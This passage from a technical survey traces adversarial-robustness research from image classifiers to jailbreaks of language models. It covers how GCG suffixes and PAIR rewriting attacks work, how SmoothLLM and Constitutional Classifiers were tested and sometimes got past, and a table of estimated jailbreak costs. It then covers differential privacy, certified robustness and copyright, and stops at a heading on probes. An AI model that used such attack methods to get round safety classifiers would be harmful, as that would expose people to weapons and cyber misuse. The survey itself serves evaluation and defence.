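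$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq y,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_\infty$ means the largest change to any single number. The threat model is otherwise generous to the attacker, who usually knows the network's weights and how the defence works, and who wins with any wrong label.

The limit on how much each pixel value may change, often 8 out of 255, is useful only as a way to keep the altered picture looking like the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that the permitted changes should capture this perceptual similarity. If the altered picture still shows the same thing, the old label is still correct, so a computer can count errors without anyone looking at the pictures.

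The limit has to be small for this to work. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale. That result can't be right, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same flat grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L$ is a number for how wrong a prediction is. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each picture:

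$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, finding the most damaging change $\delta$ to a given picture. The outer minimum is the developer's, finding weights for which even that change does little harm. In practice the two alternate:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
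2. Give each picture a random change within the limit. Work out which way to nudge each pixel to raise the loss, take a small step in that direction, and pull back any pixel that has passed the limit. Repeat a few times.
3. Replace each picture with its altered version, but keep the label.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, then start again with a new batch.

The direction in step 2 comes from the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the loss.

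If the inner maximum were small for every picture, no permitted change could fool the network. But the search finds only an approximate maximum, so the guarantee depends on experimental evidence. For a handful of pictures, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points and found that it ended at nearly the same loss each time. They took this as evidence that no nearby change was much worse, at least none that a gradient search could find.

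On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, a network given adversarial training labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8% under the hardest test. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such defences, an ordinary network scores 94.78% on unaltered pictures and 0.0% on altered ones. Adversarial training therefore lowered normal accuracy by about eight points and raised accuracy under attack from zero to almost half.

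Progress since then has been slow. As of April 2026 the best entry on RobustBench, a network from 2024, scored 73.71%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced that network, suggests that part of the remaining gap is due to the pictures rather than the network. When people were shown the altered pictures that the network had got wrong, they misread many of them too. The changes to those pictures were within the limit, but the pictures no longer clearly showed the same thing, so the limit was an imperfect proxy even for the problem it was made for.

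### Tests that were too weak

The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network was 56.1% when the search for a damaging change to each image took one step, 50.0% when it took seven and 45.8% when it took twenty. A one-step test alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points.

The error is much larger when a defence disables the test. Many proposed defences made the gradient useless, sometimes on purpose, so a search that relied on it failed to find damaging changes that still existed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences without formal proofs from one leading conference, all of which supposedly withstood an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on this effect. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, staying within the threat model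 that each defence's designers had chosen. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on the effect, and its reported results held up.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test is broken. One easy check is to let the attacker change the image without limit. Accuracy should then fall to zero, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. If it stays above zero, the attacker's search is failing, and the test is not evidence that the defence works.

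Episodes like this made adaptive evaluation, testing a defence with attacks designed specifically against it, the standard. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from three top conferences, almost all of which had already undergone some adaptive testing, and got past all thirteen. When told of the results, the designers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply.

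Designers often made the mistake of reusing an attack that somebody else had tailored to an earlier defence. An adaptive test is itself a technique built for one target, and it loses most of its value when used unchanged on another. Tramèr and colleagues developed their thirteen attacks with existing tools by studying each defence and working out what it depended on, and they concluded that this work cannot be automated.

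### The move to language models

A jailbreak looks like the same problem as an altered image, since in both cases someone designs an input to make a network do the wrong thing. Many researchers moved from images to jailbreaks, including Carlini and Tramèr. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), begins with altered images and ends with jailbreaks, including a defence called SmoothLLM that adapts an idea from image robustness. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Carlini and Tramèr wrote with two colleagues, is the fullest account of what changed between the two problems.

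The most direct borrowing is adversarial training on known jailbreaks, in which developers add prompts that have worked to the model's refusal training. This keeps the outer minimization of the min-max formula but replaces the inner maximization with a list of known prompts. The model learns to resist the worst prompts found so far, which may be far from the worst possible.

Other researchers apply the training loop to activations instead of text. They look for the small change to a layer's activations that most increases the chance of a harmful answer, then train the model to refuse despite that change. Because activations vary continuously, gradient search and the formula both work again. But the limit on the size of the change no longer has a clear meaning. With images, a limit of eight brightness levels meant that the altered picture still showed the same thing. With activations, nobody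 knows which prompts would move a layer's activations by a given distance, or whether real jailbreaks stay within the limit.

A third approach uses separate classifiers to check the model's inputs or outputs and block any that look harmful. It draws least on the image research and has produced some of the best results.

Rando and colleagues object that none of these methods makes it possible to analyse a system's security formally, and they cite defences whose first evaluations overestimated their robustness. In 2025, adaptive evaluation contradicted the reported results of many published defences for language models.

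### Four assumptions that did not survive

Research on adversarial images limited how much an attacker could change the input, because the right answer depends on the picture, and turning a cat into a dog does not count as fooling a classifier. A jailbreak prompt doesn't have to resemble any original. Instructions for a nerve agent are the wrong output whatever prompt produced them, so researchers let the attacker write anything at any length. Rando and colleagues describe robustness within the old limit as necessary but not sufficient for real security. A network that fails on invisible changes certainly isn't secure, so the limit gave researchers a shared minimum for comparing defences, which jailbreak research lacks.

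Image classification has a formal definition of error because whether a label is wrong is a matter of fact, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when it contains nothing useful. If a defence filters outputs with a model much like the judge, both miss the same harmful answers and the defence gets a nearly perfect score. People without expertise also struggle to judge answers, since they can't tell whether plausible bomb instructions would work.

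The definition also has to cover refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Jailbreaks also need a severity scale, which an image classifier's mistakes did not, because some jailbreaks are worse than others. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating them by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The proposal is based on the severity scale that security teams use for software flaws.

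An automated search for adversarial images can change pixel values slightly and use a smooth loss to guide each change. This is harder with text, because there are no intermediate values between two words and no formula for harm to guide the search. Researchers substitute crude targets, such as making the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, but the search is still slow and unreliable. Rando and colleagues write that people still beat automated searches at attacking language models, whereas in image research automated searches are better than people at finding the worst case.

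In image tests, a low attack success rate was evidence of robustness because the search came reasonably close to the worst permitted change. On a jailbreak benchmark, the same low rate could come from a strong defence or a poor search. Of the assumptions lost in the move to jailbreaks, the assumption of a thorough search is probably the easiest to overlook, because the score looks the same in both cases.

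Research on altered images assumed that the attacker could not change the model. An attacker who could retrain a classifier could make it fail at its job, which would prove nothing. But someone who wants weapons advice from a language model has a real reason to retrain it, and doesn't mind if it gets worse at other tasks. Researchers therefore now try to build models that resist fine-tuning, against an attacker with strictly more power than the image field considered. As with suppressed knowledge, the old assumption holds only while the company keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning.

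### Is the pessimism justified?

Rando and colleagues conclude that problems in adversarial machine learning have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of research may produce little meaningful progress. They also respond to several possible objections.

Rando and colleagues object to work that aims at scientific understanding without a problem defined precisely enough to measure progress. They see little hope of solving the vague version of a problem if researchers can't solve the carefully defined one. They accept that showing real vulnerabilities is worthwhile even when "harm" is loosely defined. Some would say that the field has now turned to the real problem, and that everyone knew tiny pixel changes were a toy one. Researchers could invent toy problems for text too, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but have mostly preferred not to.

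Others think jailbreaks ought to be easier to defend against than altered images. A classifier has to recognise guacamole and also never mistake a cat for it, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid explaining how to build explosives, whatever the context. But the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, so it is hard even to state what the model must not say. Later attacks defeated detectors for altered images that resembled the methods that look for a telltale direction in a chatbot's activations, which is a discouraging precedent for those methods.

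The strongest practical objection is that companies don't need a guarantee, because several imperfect safeguards together might make misuse rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect people, but they worry that complicated and secret systems keep outsiders from testing them properly. They point to earlier security failures that followed when researchers were kept out. They also agree that newer models are harder to break with an average attack, but they see only slight progress against the worst case.

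Their argument describes the research literature well, but it is weaker as a forecast of what a company can achieve with a narrower goal and a large testing budget. The best evidence on that comes from Anthropic, where two of the four authors work.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried to prevent universal jailbreaks rather than every harmful answer. A universal jailbreak is a prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in some field. They reason that an amateur trying to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't check the answers, so an occasional success is of limited use.

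The defence consists of two classifiers around the model. Its developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then generates thousands of example questions and answers of both kinds, which other programs translate, reword and disguise as jailbreaks. The developers train both classifiers on these examples. One classifier checks the user's input. The other checks the answer as the model writes it and estimates after every token whether the finished text will be harmful, so it can stop the answer partway through.

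To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part. Anthropic told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with what the model would have written without safeguards, and an answer qualified for payment if it had at least half the detail. Unlike real attackers, participants could also learn which of their answers had qualified and try again.

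Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail the unguarded model gave. When the graders required about the same detail as that model, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all reports. Many of the best scores came from exploiting the grading rather than from getting dangerous help. One report seemed to succeed at everything until the team found a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier triggered. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this error.

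Sharma and colleagues roughly calculate what this means for an attacker. Suppose a weapon takes $N$ steps and each step has a 60% chance of a detailed answer. If all the steps need one and the chances are independent, the probability of getting the whole recipe is $0.6^N$, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They call their model illustrative, and it should be treated that way because attackers can retry a step, they may already know some steps, and the questions varied a lot in difficulty. Over 30 reports answered the easiest question at half detail, but only four answered the hardest.

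The prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A second version, restricted to chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. People usually quote the second version's figures, but the prototype was the system that withstood the 3,000 hours of red-teaming. The second version had been through only automated tests, a kind of evidence that image research had given people reason to distrust.

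Anthropic then opened a system guarding against chemical-weapons questions to public attack for a week in February 2025. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page that accompanied the paper, 339 people spent around 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, against the same classifiers, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Conditions were easier for attackers than in real use, because they got instant grading and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged, whereas in real use it could watch for repeated attempts and patch the weaknesses it found. A later version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, has a lower refusal rate of 0.05%, and in over 1,700 hours of attacks nobody got full answers to all eight of its target questions.

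### A limit on effort instead of pixels

By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had broken the safeguards of every leading system it had tested. Davies (2025), of the institute, adds in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break them had risen for some models from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. More capable models were barely more resistant than less capable ones, which suggests that the gains came from work on safeguards rather than from greater capability.

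The research nonprofit FAR.AI measured the same thing in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) describes how it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four deployed models under identical conditions, using a toolkit that recombines known jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and estimated how much an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

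| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all fields, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |

The clearest evidence that defences have improved comes from FAR.AI. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, had worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* (2026), had until recently been pessimistic about such defences. Every weakness FAR.AI found was of a known type, and other companies had already deployed defences against it.

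The comparison gives stronger evidence that a model is weak than that it is strong. Testing every model under the same conditions makes the ranking fair, but an adaptive evaluation has to tailor its attacks to each defence, and Tramèr and colleagues' work on thirteen defences shows how much that can matter. FAR.AI calls its result a floor. Its prices are based on a low-effort attacker, and an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models.

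Jailbreak research inherited this habit of suspicion from the image field. Anthropic paid strangers to attack its system and told them how it worked, and FAR.AI warns readers not to treat a good score as a certificate. The bounded problem did not transfer, and neither did the min-max formula in any form that measures how safe a model is. Testers now limit the attacker's hours or dollars instead. That is closer to what a company needs to know, since a terrorist is constrained by a budget rather than by how far each pixel may change. But a pixel limit of 8/255 means the same today as it did in 2017, while the time or money needed for a jailbreak depends on the available tools and can fall sharply as soon as someone publishes a better one.

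Robustness also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. One benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards on chemical weapons, and it covers 54 models. In November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and one success is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak. A company may also prevent a success by closing the attacker's account after it notices repeated failures.

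## Differential privacy: from protecting individuals to certifying robustness

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect the published result of a computation. Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for organisations that want to release statistics without exposing anyone in the data. Other researchers later applied its central inequality to image classifiers, which led to the first proofs of robustness for large networks. A jailbreak defence grew out of that work, although it uses little of the original proof. Researchers have also proposed a relaxed version of the inequality as a test for copyright.

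### Hiding one record

Suppose a hospital publishes a daily count of its patients with HIV. If the count goes from 41 to 42 on the day Anna arrives, a reader who knows that nobody else came or left learns that she has HIV. The hospital can prevent this by adding a random number to the count before publishing it. A published count of 43 could then easily have come from either 41 or 42 patients.

Let $A$ be any computation with randomness in it, such as the noisy count. $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two databases $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

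$$\Pr[A(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(d') \in S] + \delta.$$

The definition of unlearning has the same form but compares an unlearned model with a retrained one. In the hospital example, $\varepsilon$ depends on how much noise the hospital adds. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so noise from a Laplace distribution (which has a sharper peak than the bell curve) with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$ is enough to satisfy differential privacy with $\delta = 0$. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the standard deviation is about 2.8, and no published figure is more than about 1.65 times as probable with Anna in the database as without her.

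Nothing anyone does with the published figure can weaken this guarantee, because they have only the noisy number. However, the guarantee weakens when the databases differ by more than one record. If Anna has two records, $\varepsilon$ doubles, so the definition protects a person well only if her data are in one record or a few.

### An image as a database

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced PixelDP, a method that treats a single image as the database and its pixels as the records. Differential privacy then limits how much a small change to the image can affect the probabilities of the network's outputs, which is close to what researchers want from a robust classifier.

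The standard definition counts how many records differ, but someone attacking an image may change every pixel slightly. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a distance between images, such as $\ell_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. They proved a robustness theorem for images within a chosen distance of each other, rather than assuming that the result for databases would apply to images.

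A PixelDP network has a layer, usually near the start, that adds random noise. The amount depends on the distance it should withstand and on how much the layers before the noise can magnify a change. To classify an image $x$, the system runs the network many times with fresh noise and averages the score, between 0 and 1, that each label receives. Call the average for label $i$ $\mathbb{E}[A_i(x)]$. The top label $k$ is safe from every change within the distance if

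$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)] > e^{2\varepsilon} \max_{i \neq k} \mathbb{E}[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

The factor $e^{2\varepsilon}$ comes from applying the privacy inequality twice. If $\delta = 0$, a permitted change can divide the top label's score by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ and multiply a rival's by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The top label is therefore guaranteed to stay ahead if its original score is more than $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times every rival's.

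If $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, then $e^{2\varepsilon}$ is about 2.72. Scores of 0.75 and 0.25 pass, because $2.72 \times 0.25 = 0.68$, which is less than 0.75. In the worst case, the first score falls to 0.455 and the second rises to 0.412, so the first is still higher. Scores of 0.70 and 0.30 fail, because $2.72 \times 0.30 = 0.82$, which is more than 0.70.

An image that fails the check may still be safe. In the second example, the two scores add up to 1 and the other label's score can't rise above 0.495, so the top label's score must stay at or above 0.505 and the prediction wouldn't change. The general condition doesn't use the fact that the scores add up to 1, so it can reject a robust prediction. The chance that it accepts a fragile one is small, and comes only from estimating the averages with a limited number of runs.

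A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to an input can alter the output. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, unlike a test against known attacks. Because a certified label can still be wrong, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and with a certificate. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the unprotected network was right 77.5% of the time. A PixelDP version, built for an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.1 with brightness running from 0 to 1, was right on 68.3% of unaltered images. Its certified accuracy was 59% for changes smaller than 0.09. Certifying a prediction typically took 300 noisy runs and about 42 times as long as a single run.

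Lecuyer and colleagues state that training a PixelDP network does not make it differentially private with respect to its training data. A hospital that trusted the name and trained one on patients' scans would make the network's predictions more robust but would not protect the patients' privacy.

The choice of distance also matters. PixelDP did well against attacks limited by $\ell_2$ distance, but much worse when the attacker could change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, the usual limit in adversarial training research. When that amount was 0.06, PixelDP's accuracy fell to zero, while Mądry and colleagues' network still scored 22%.

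### A larger radius without the privacy theory

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, kept the noise and replaced the privacy argument. Their smoothed classifier returns whichever label an ordinary classifier most often gives to $x$ after Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the winning label gets at least a share $p_A$ of these votes and every other label at most $p_B$. Then no change to the image with an $\ell_2$ size below

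$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability to a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.75)$ is about 0.67 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.25)$ is about −0.67.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and vote shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the radius $R$ is about 0.34. For the same noise and votes, the largest radius that PixelDP's formulas can certify is about 0.09.

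The improvement comes from guaranteeing only what robustness requires, which is that the winning label stays the same. Differential privacy limits the change in probability of every possible set of outputs. Cohen and colleagues considered all the classifiers that would produce the observed votes at $x$ and found that the one that loses its winning label soonest, as the image moves in a given direction, has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. $R$ is the distance at which this classifier loses that label. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the votes alone. Their analysis no longer used differential privacy, so they dropped it from the method's name.

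On ImageNet, the certified accuracy depended heavily on the radius:

| $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel value by the full 255, or 1,000 values by 8 each. This is small compared with the usual per-pixel limit, which allows a change of 8 to every one of the roughly 150,000 values in a 224-by-224 colour photograph, an $\ell_2$ distance of about 12.

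A better type of noise probably wouldn't help much. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) derives lower bounds, inspired by differential privacy, on how much noise any such method needs. For $\ell_2$ distance, Gaussian noise exceeds the lower bound by a factor that grows only as $\sqrt{\log d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values.

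The radius is small, but the theorem holds for every image within $R$, regardless of how the underlying classifier works or how the attacker searches.

### From noisy pixels to misspelled prompts

Gaussian noise doesn't work on text because there are no values between one character and the next. In *SMOOTHLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) instead changed some of a prompt's characters at random to defend against GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of apparently meaningless characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request to make the model comply. They found that changing 10% of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%.

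SmoothLLM works as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly change $q$% of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy $Q_j$, and have a judge, $\mathrm{JB}$, mark each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't.
3. Take a vote, $V = 1$ if $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{JB}(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_j)) > \frac{1}{2}$, and $V = 0$ otherwise.
4. Return one of the answers whose mark agrees with $V$.

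GCG had succeeded against two open models, Vicuna (98% of the time) and Llama 2 (51%). With more than six copies and enough changed characters, SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%. It also made the models less useful. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed.

For their theoretical guarantee, Robey and colleagues assumed that suffixes are "$k$-unstable". Write $G$ for the harmful request, $S$ for a suffix that makes the model answer it, and $d_H(S, S')$ for the number of positions at which $S$ and an altered suffix $S'$ differ. Then $S$ is $k$-unstable if

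$$\mathrm{JB}(\mathrm{LLM}([G; S'])) = 0 \iff d_H(S, S') \ge k.$$

In other words, the attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed, and always works before that. The assumption makes it possible to calculate $\alpha$, the probability that one altered copy gets a harmless answer, from the lengths of the prompt and suffix. The defence works if at least half of the $N$ copies get harmless answers. If $X$ is the number that do, the probability of this is

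$$\Pr[X \ge N/2], \qquad X \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(N, \alpha),$$

which is the chance of at least half heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$.

If a single altered copy is safe with probability $\alpha = 0.8$, a vote of ten copies is safe 99.4% of the time. But if an attack still works after most changes and $\alpha$ is only 0.3, the vote is safe 15% of the time, half as often as a single altered copy.

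The guarantees of PixelDP and randomized smoothing cover every input within a given distance of the original, however the attacker found it. SmoothLLM's formula covers only suffixes that stop working when $k$ characters are changed. The distance now measures how much the defender changes the attacker's text, rather than limiting what the attacker may do, so the attacker can search for a suffix that still works after those changes.

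Robey and colleagues call the assumption a simplification and say that SmoothLLM and randomized smoothing are not directly comparable, but still call their result a certificate. The formula also depends on a judge that is always right. A company with such a judge wouldn't need a vote, since it could block every answer the judge marked as harmful.

Some existing attacks, such as PAIR, did not rely on a fragile suffix. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, so the jailbreak works through its meaning. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also tried to adapt GCG to their defence. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM doesn't provide, so they attacked a substitute that does and then tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These suffixes were no stronger than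 the original ones. Some image defences had earlier survived only because gradient searches failed on them, so this result is weak evidence that no better attack exists.

### Measuring how often attacks survive

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether suffixes really are $k$-unstable. They ran GCG and PAIR against small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, with 7 billion weights each, and changed more and more characters. The assumption rarely held. Success rates fell quickly at first but then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with individual characters replaced at random, the success rate after $i$ changes was roughly

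$$0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i} + 0.013,$$

so about 1.3% of attempts would succeed however many characters changed. PAIR generally levelled off at a higher rate.

They describe the old assumption as overly conservative. That is true below $k$ changes, where the assumption is that every attack succeeds. At $k$ or more changes, however, the assumption is that every attack fails, which overstates the protection.

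Their replacement is a "$(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable" suffix, which still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ after at least $k$ of its characters have changed. The chance that a single copy gets a harmless answer is then at least $(1 - \varepsilon)$ times the chance that $k$ or more of the random changes land in the suffix. In their example, a company that accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$ finds from the fitted curve that it needs $k = 6$.

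This $\varepsilon$ has little in common with the $\varepsilon$ of differential privacy. A hospital sets the privacy $\varepsilon$ by choosing how much noise to add, and the inequality then holds against any reader. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate theirs from attacks already run, and say it must be measured again for each model and attack. They also assume the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes.

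An average success rate can mislead here as well. If every altered copy independently had a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer, a majority vote of ten copies would fail about three times in a million. But the same 5% could come from one suffix in 20 that still works after almost any change. The vote would then fail about 5% of the time, and an attacker who found such a suffix could keep using it.

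Work on stronger proofs continues. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes smoothing by random ablation instead of Gaussian noise, and *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general. Any certificate for text still applies only to a specified set of prompts, although a jailbreak can be any text.

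### Privacy mathematics for copyright

A generative model can reproduce a poem or picture from its training data, and its user may not recognise the copy. In the United States, a copyright holder who sues must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Two poets who independently write the same poem therefore have not infringed each other's rights. The access requirement resembles the comparison in differential privacy between a result computed with someone's record and one computed without it.

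Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned the resemblance into a definition, near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work $C$, choose a "safe" model that never had access to $C$. A model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every work $C$, prompt $x$ and output $y$,

$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k} \, \mathrm{safe}_C(y \mid x).$$

If the safe model produces text very similar to a given poem with probability $2^{-100}$, and $k = 10$, the real model does so with probability at most $2^{-90}$.

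To build such a model, they split the training data in two, train a model on each half ($q_1$ and $q_2$), and combine them:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y \mid x),\, q_2(y \mid x)\}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each model recites a text from its own half of the data 50% of the time and otherwise behaves like the other model. Neither recitation survives the minimum, because only one model would produce it. This works if each copyrighted work appears in only one training example. Vyas and colleagues also give a version for works that appear in several, up to a known number.

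Vyas and colleagues list several ways that protecting copyright differs from protecting privacy. Revealing a patient's diagnosis violates privacy however it is worded, whereas copyright covers only the wording and not the ideas. A leak of a few bits can be serious for a patient, but a few bits of a novel are too little to infringe copyright. Near access-freeness also applies to a model's outputs rather than its weights, so a network that stored its whole training set but never reproduced any of it could satisfy near access-freeness while completely violating differential privacy. Their method also needs no added noise.

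Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2024) that both definitions are too strict in some ways and too lax in others. Copyright law allows, and often encourages, authors to draw heavily on earlier work. For example, the rap group 2 Live Crew copied significant parts of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the US Supreme Court accepted that a parody could do so. A model that has to behave almost as if it had never encountered the song could hardly write that parody. Choosing a safe model that draws on the song doesn't solve this, because the final model must also stay close to the safe models for all other works, including any that don't draw on the song.

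Their example of forbidding too little is Andy Warhol's series of portraits of the singer Prince. Lynn Goldsmith had allowed Warhol to use her photograph of Prince as a reference for one illustration, but he made 16 works from it. A model trained on Warhol's portraits could infringe Goldsmith's copyright even if it never had access to her photograph, so the "safe" model for the photograph would be unsafe. CommonCanvas similarly learned to draw Mickey Mouse from other people's holiday pictures.

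The parody objection is strong against using these definitions as a legal test of infringement, which is the use Elkin-Koren and colleagues mainly warn against. A company that only wants to avoid lawsuits might accept a model that is bad at parody. The Warhol objection is more serious for such a company, because its model could satisfy the definition and still infringe.

Aloni Cohen (2025) also found a mathematical problem, proving in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a near access-free model can reproduce its training data word for word. Suppose that, given a description of a children's book, $q_1$ always recites the book, while $q_2$ has only a tiny chance of doing so. The minimum is then zero for every other text, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the book the only possible output. Vyas and colleagues' theorem still holds, but $k$ is so large for that prompt that the bound is meaningless.

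Even a small, fixed $k$ isn't enough, because it limits only the leak from a single prompt. Aloni Cohen constructed models that leak a little with each answer, so a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct the entire training set. Differential privacy has rules for adding up leakage from repeated use, but near access-freeness relaxes differential privacy's definition and loses that protection. Cohen's models are artificial, and he accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in many ordinary settings.

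Aloni Cohen's proposal compares a user's behavior with two models, the real one and one trained without a particular work or anything derived from it. A training method gives "clean-room" protection if a user who is unlikely to copy protected material with the second model is also unlikely to do so with the real one. Cohen proved that differentially private training achieves this when the dataset is "golden", meaning that it contains no more than one item derived from each copyrighted work. Such a dataset could include Goldsmith's photograph or one of Warhol's portraits of it, but not both.

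The limit on her risk is about $e^{\varepsilon} \beta N$, where $N$ is the number of copyrighted works the dataset gives access to. With $\varepsilon = 5$ and 200,000 works, the limit is about 30 million times $\beta$. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk, which would require a $\beta$ of about three in a billion. Aloni Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion, and he calls the result mostly of theoretical interest. He also agrees with critics that nobody can realistically prepare enough golden data to pretrain a large general model, though it may be practical in some narrower settings.

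## Probes: from explaining a model to monitoring it

No certificate covers every possible jailbreak, so companies also monitor their models in use. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, are among the monitors that need the least compute. Researchers first built them to find out what each layer of a network had learned.

### A thermometer for every layer

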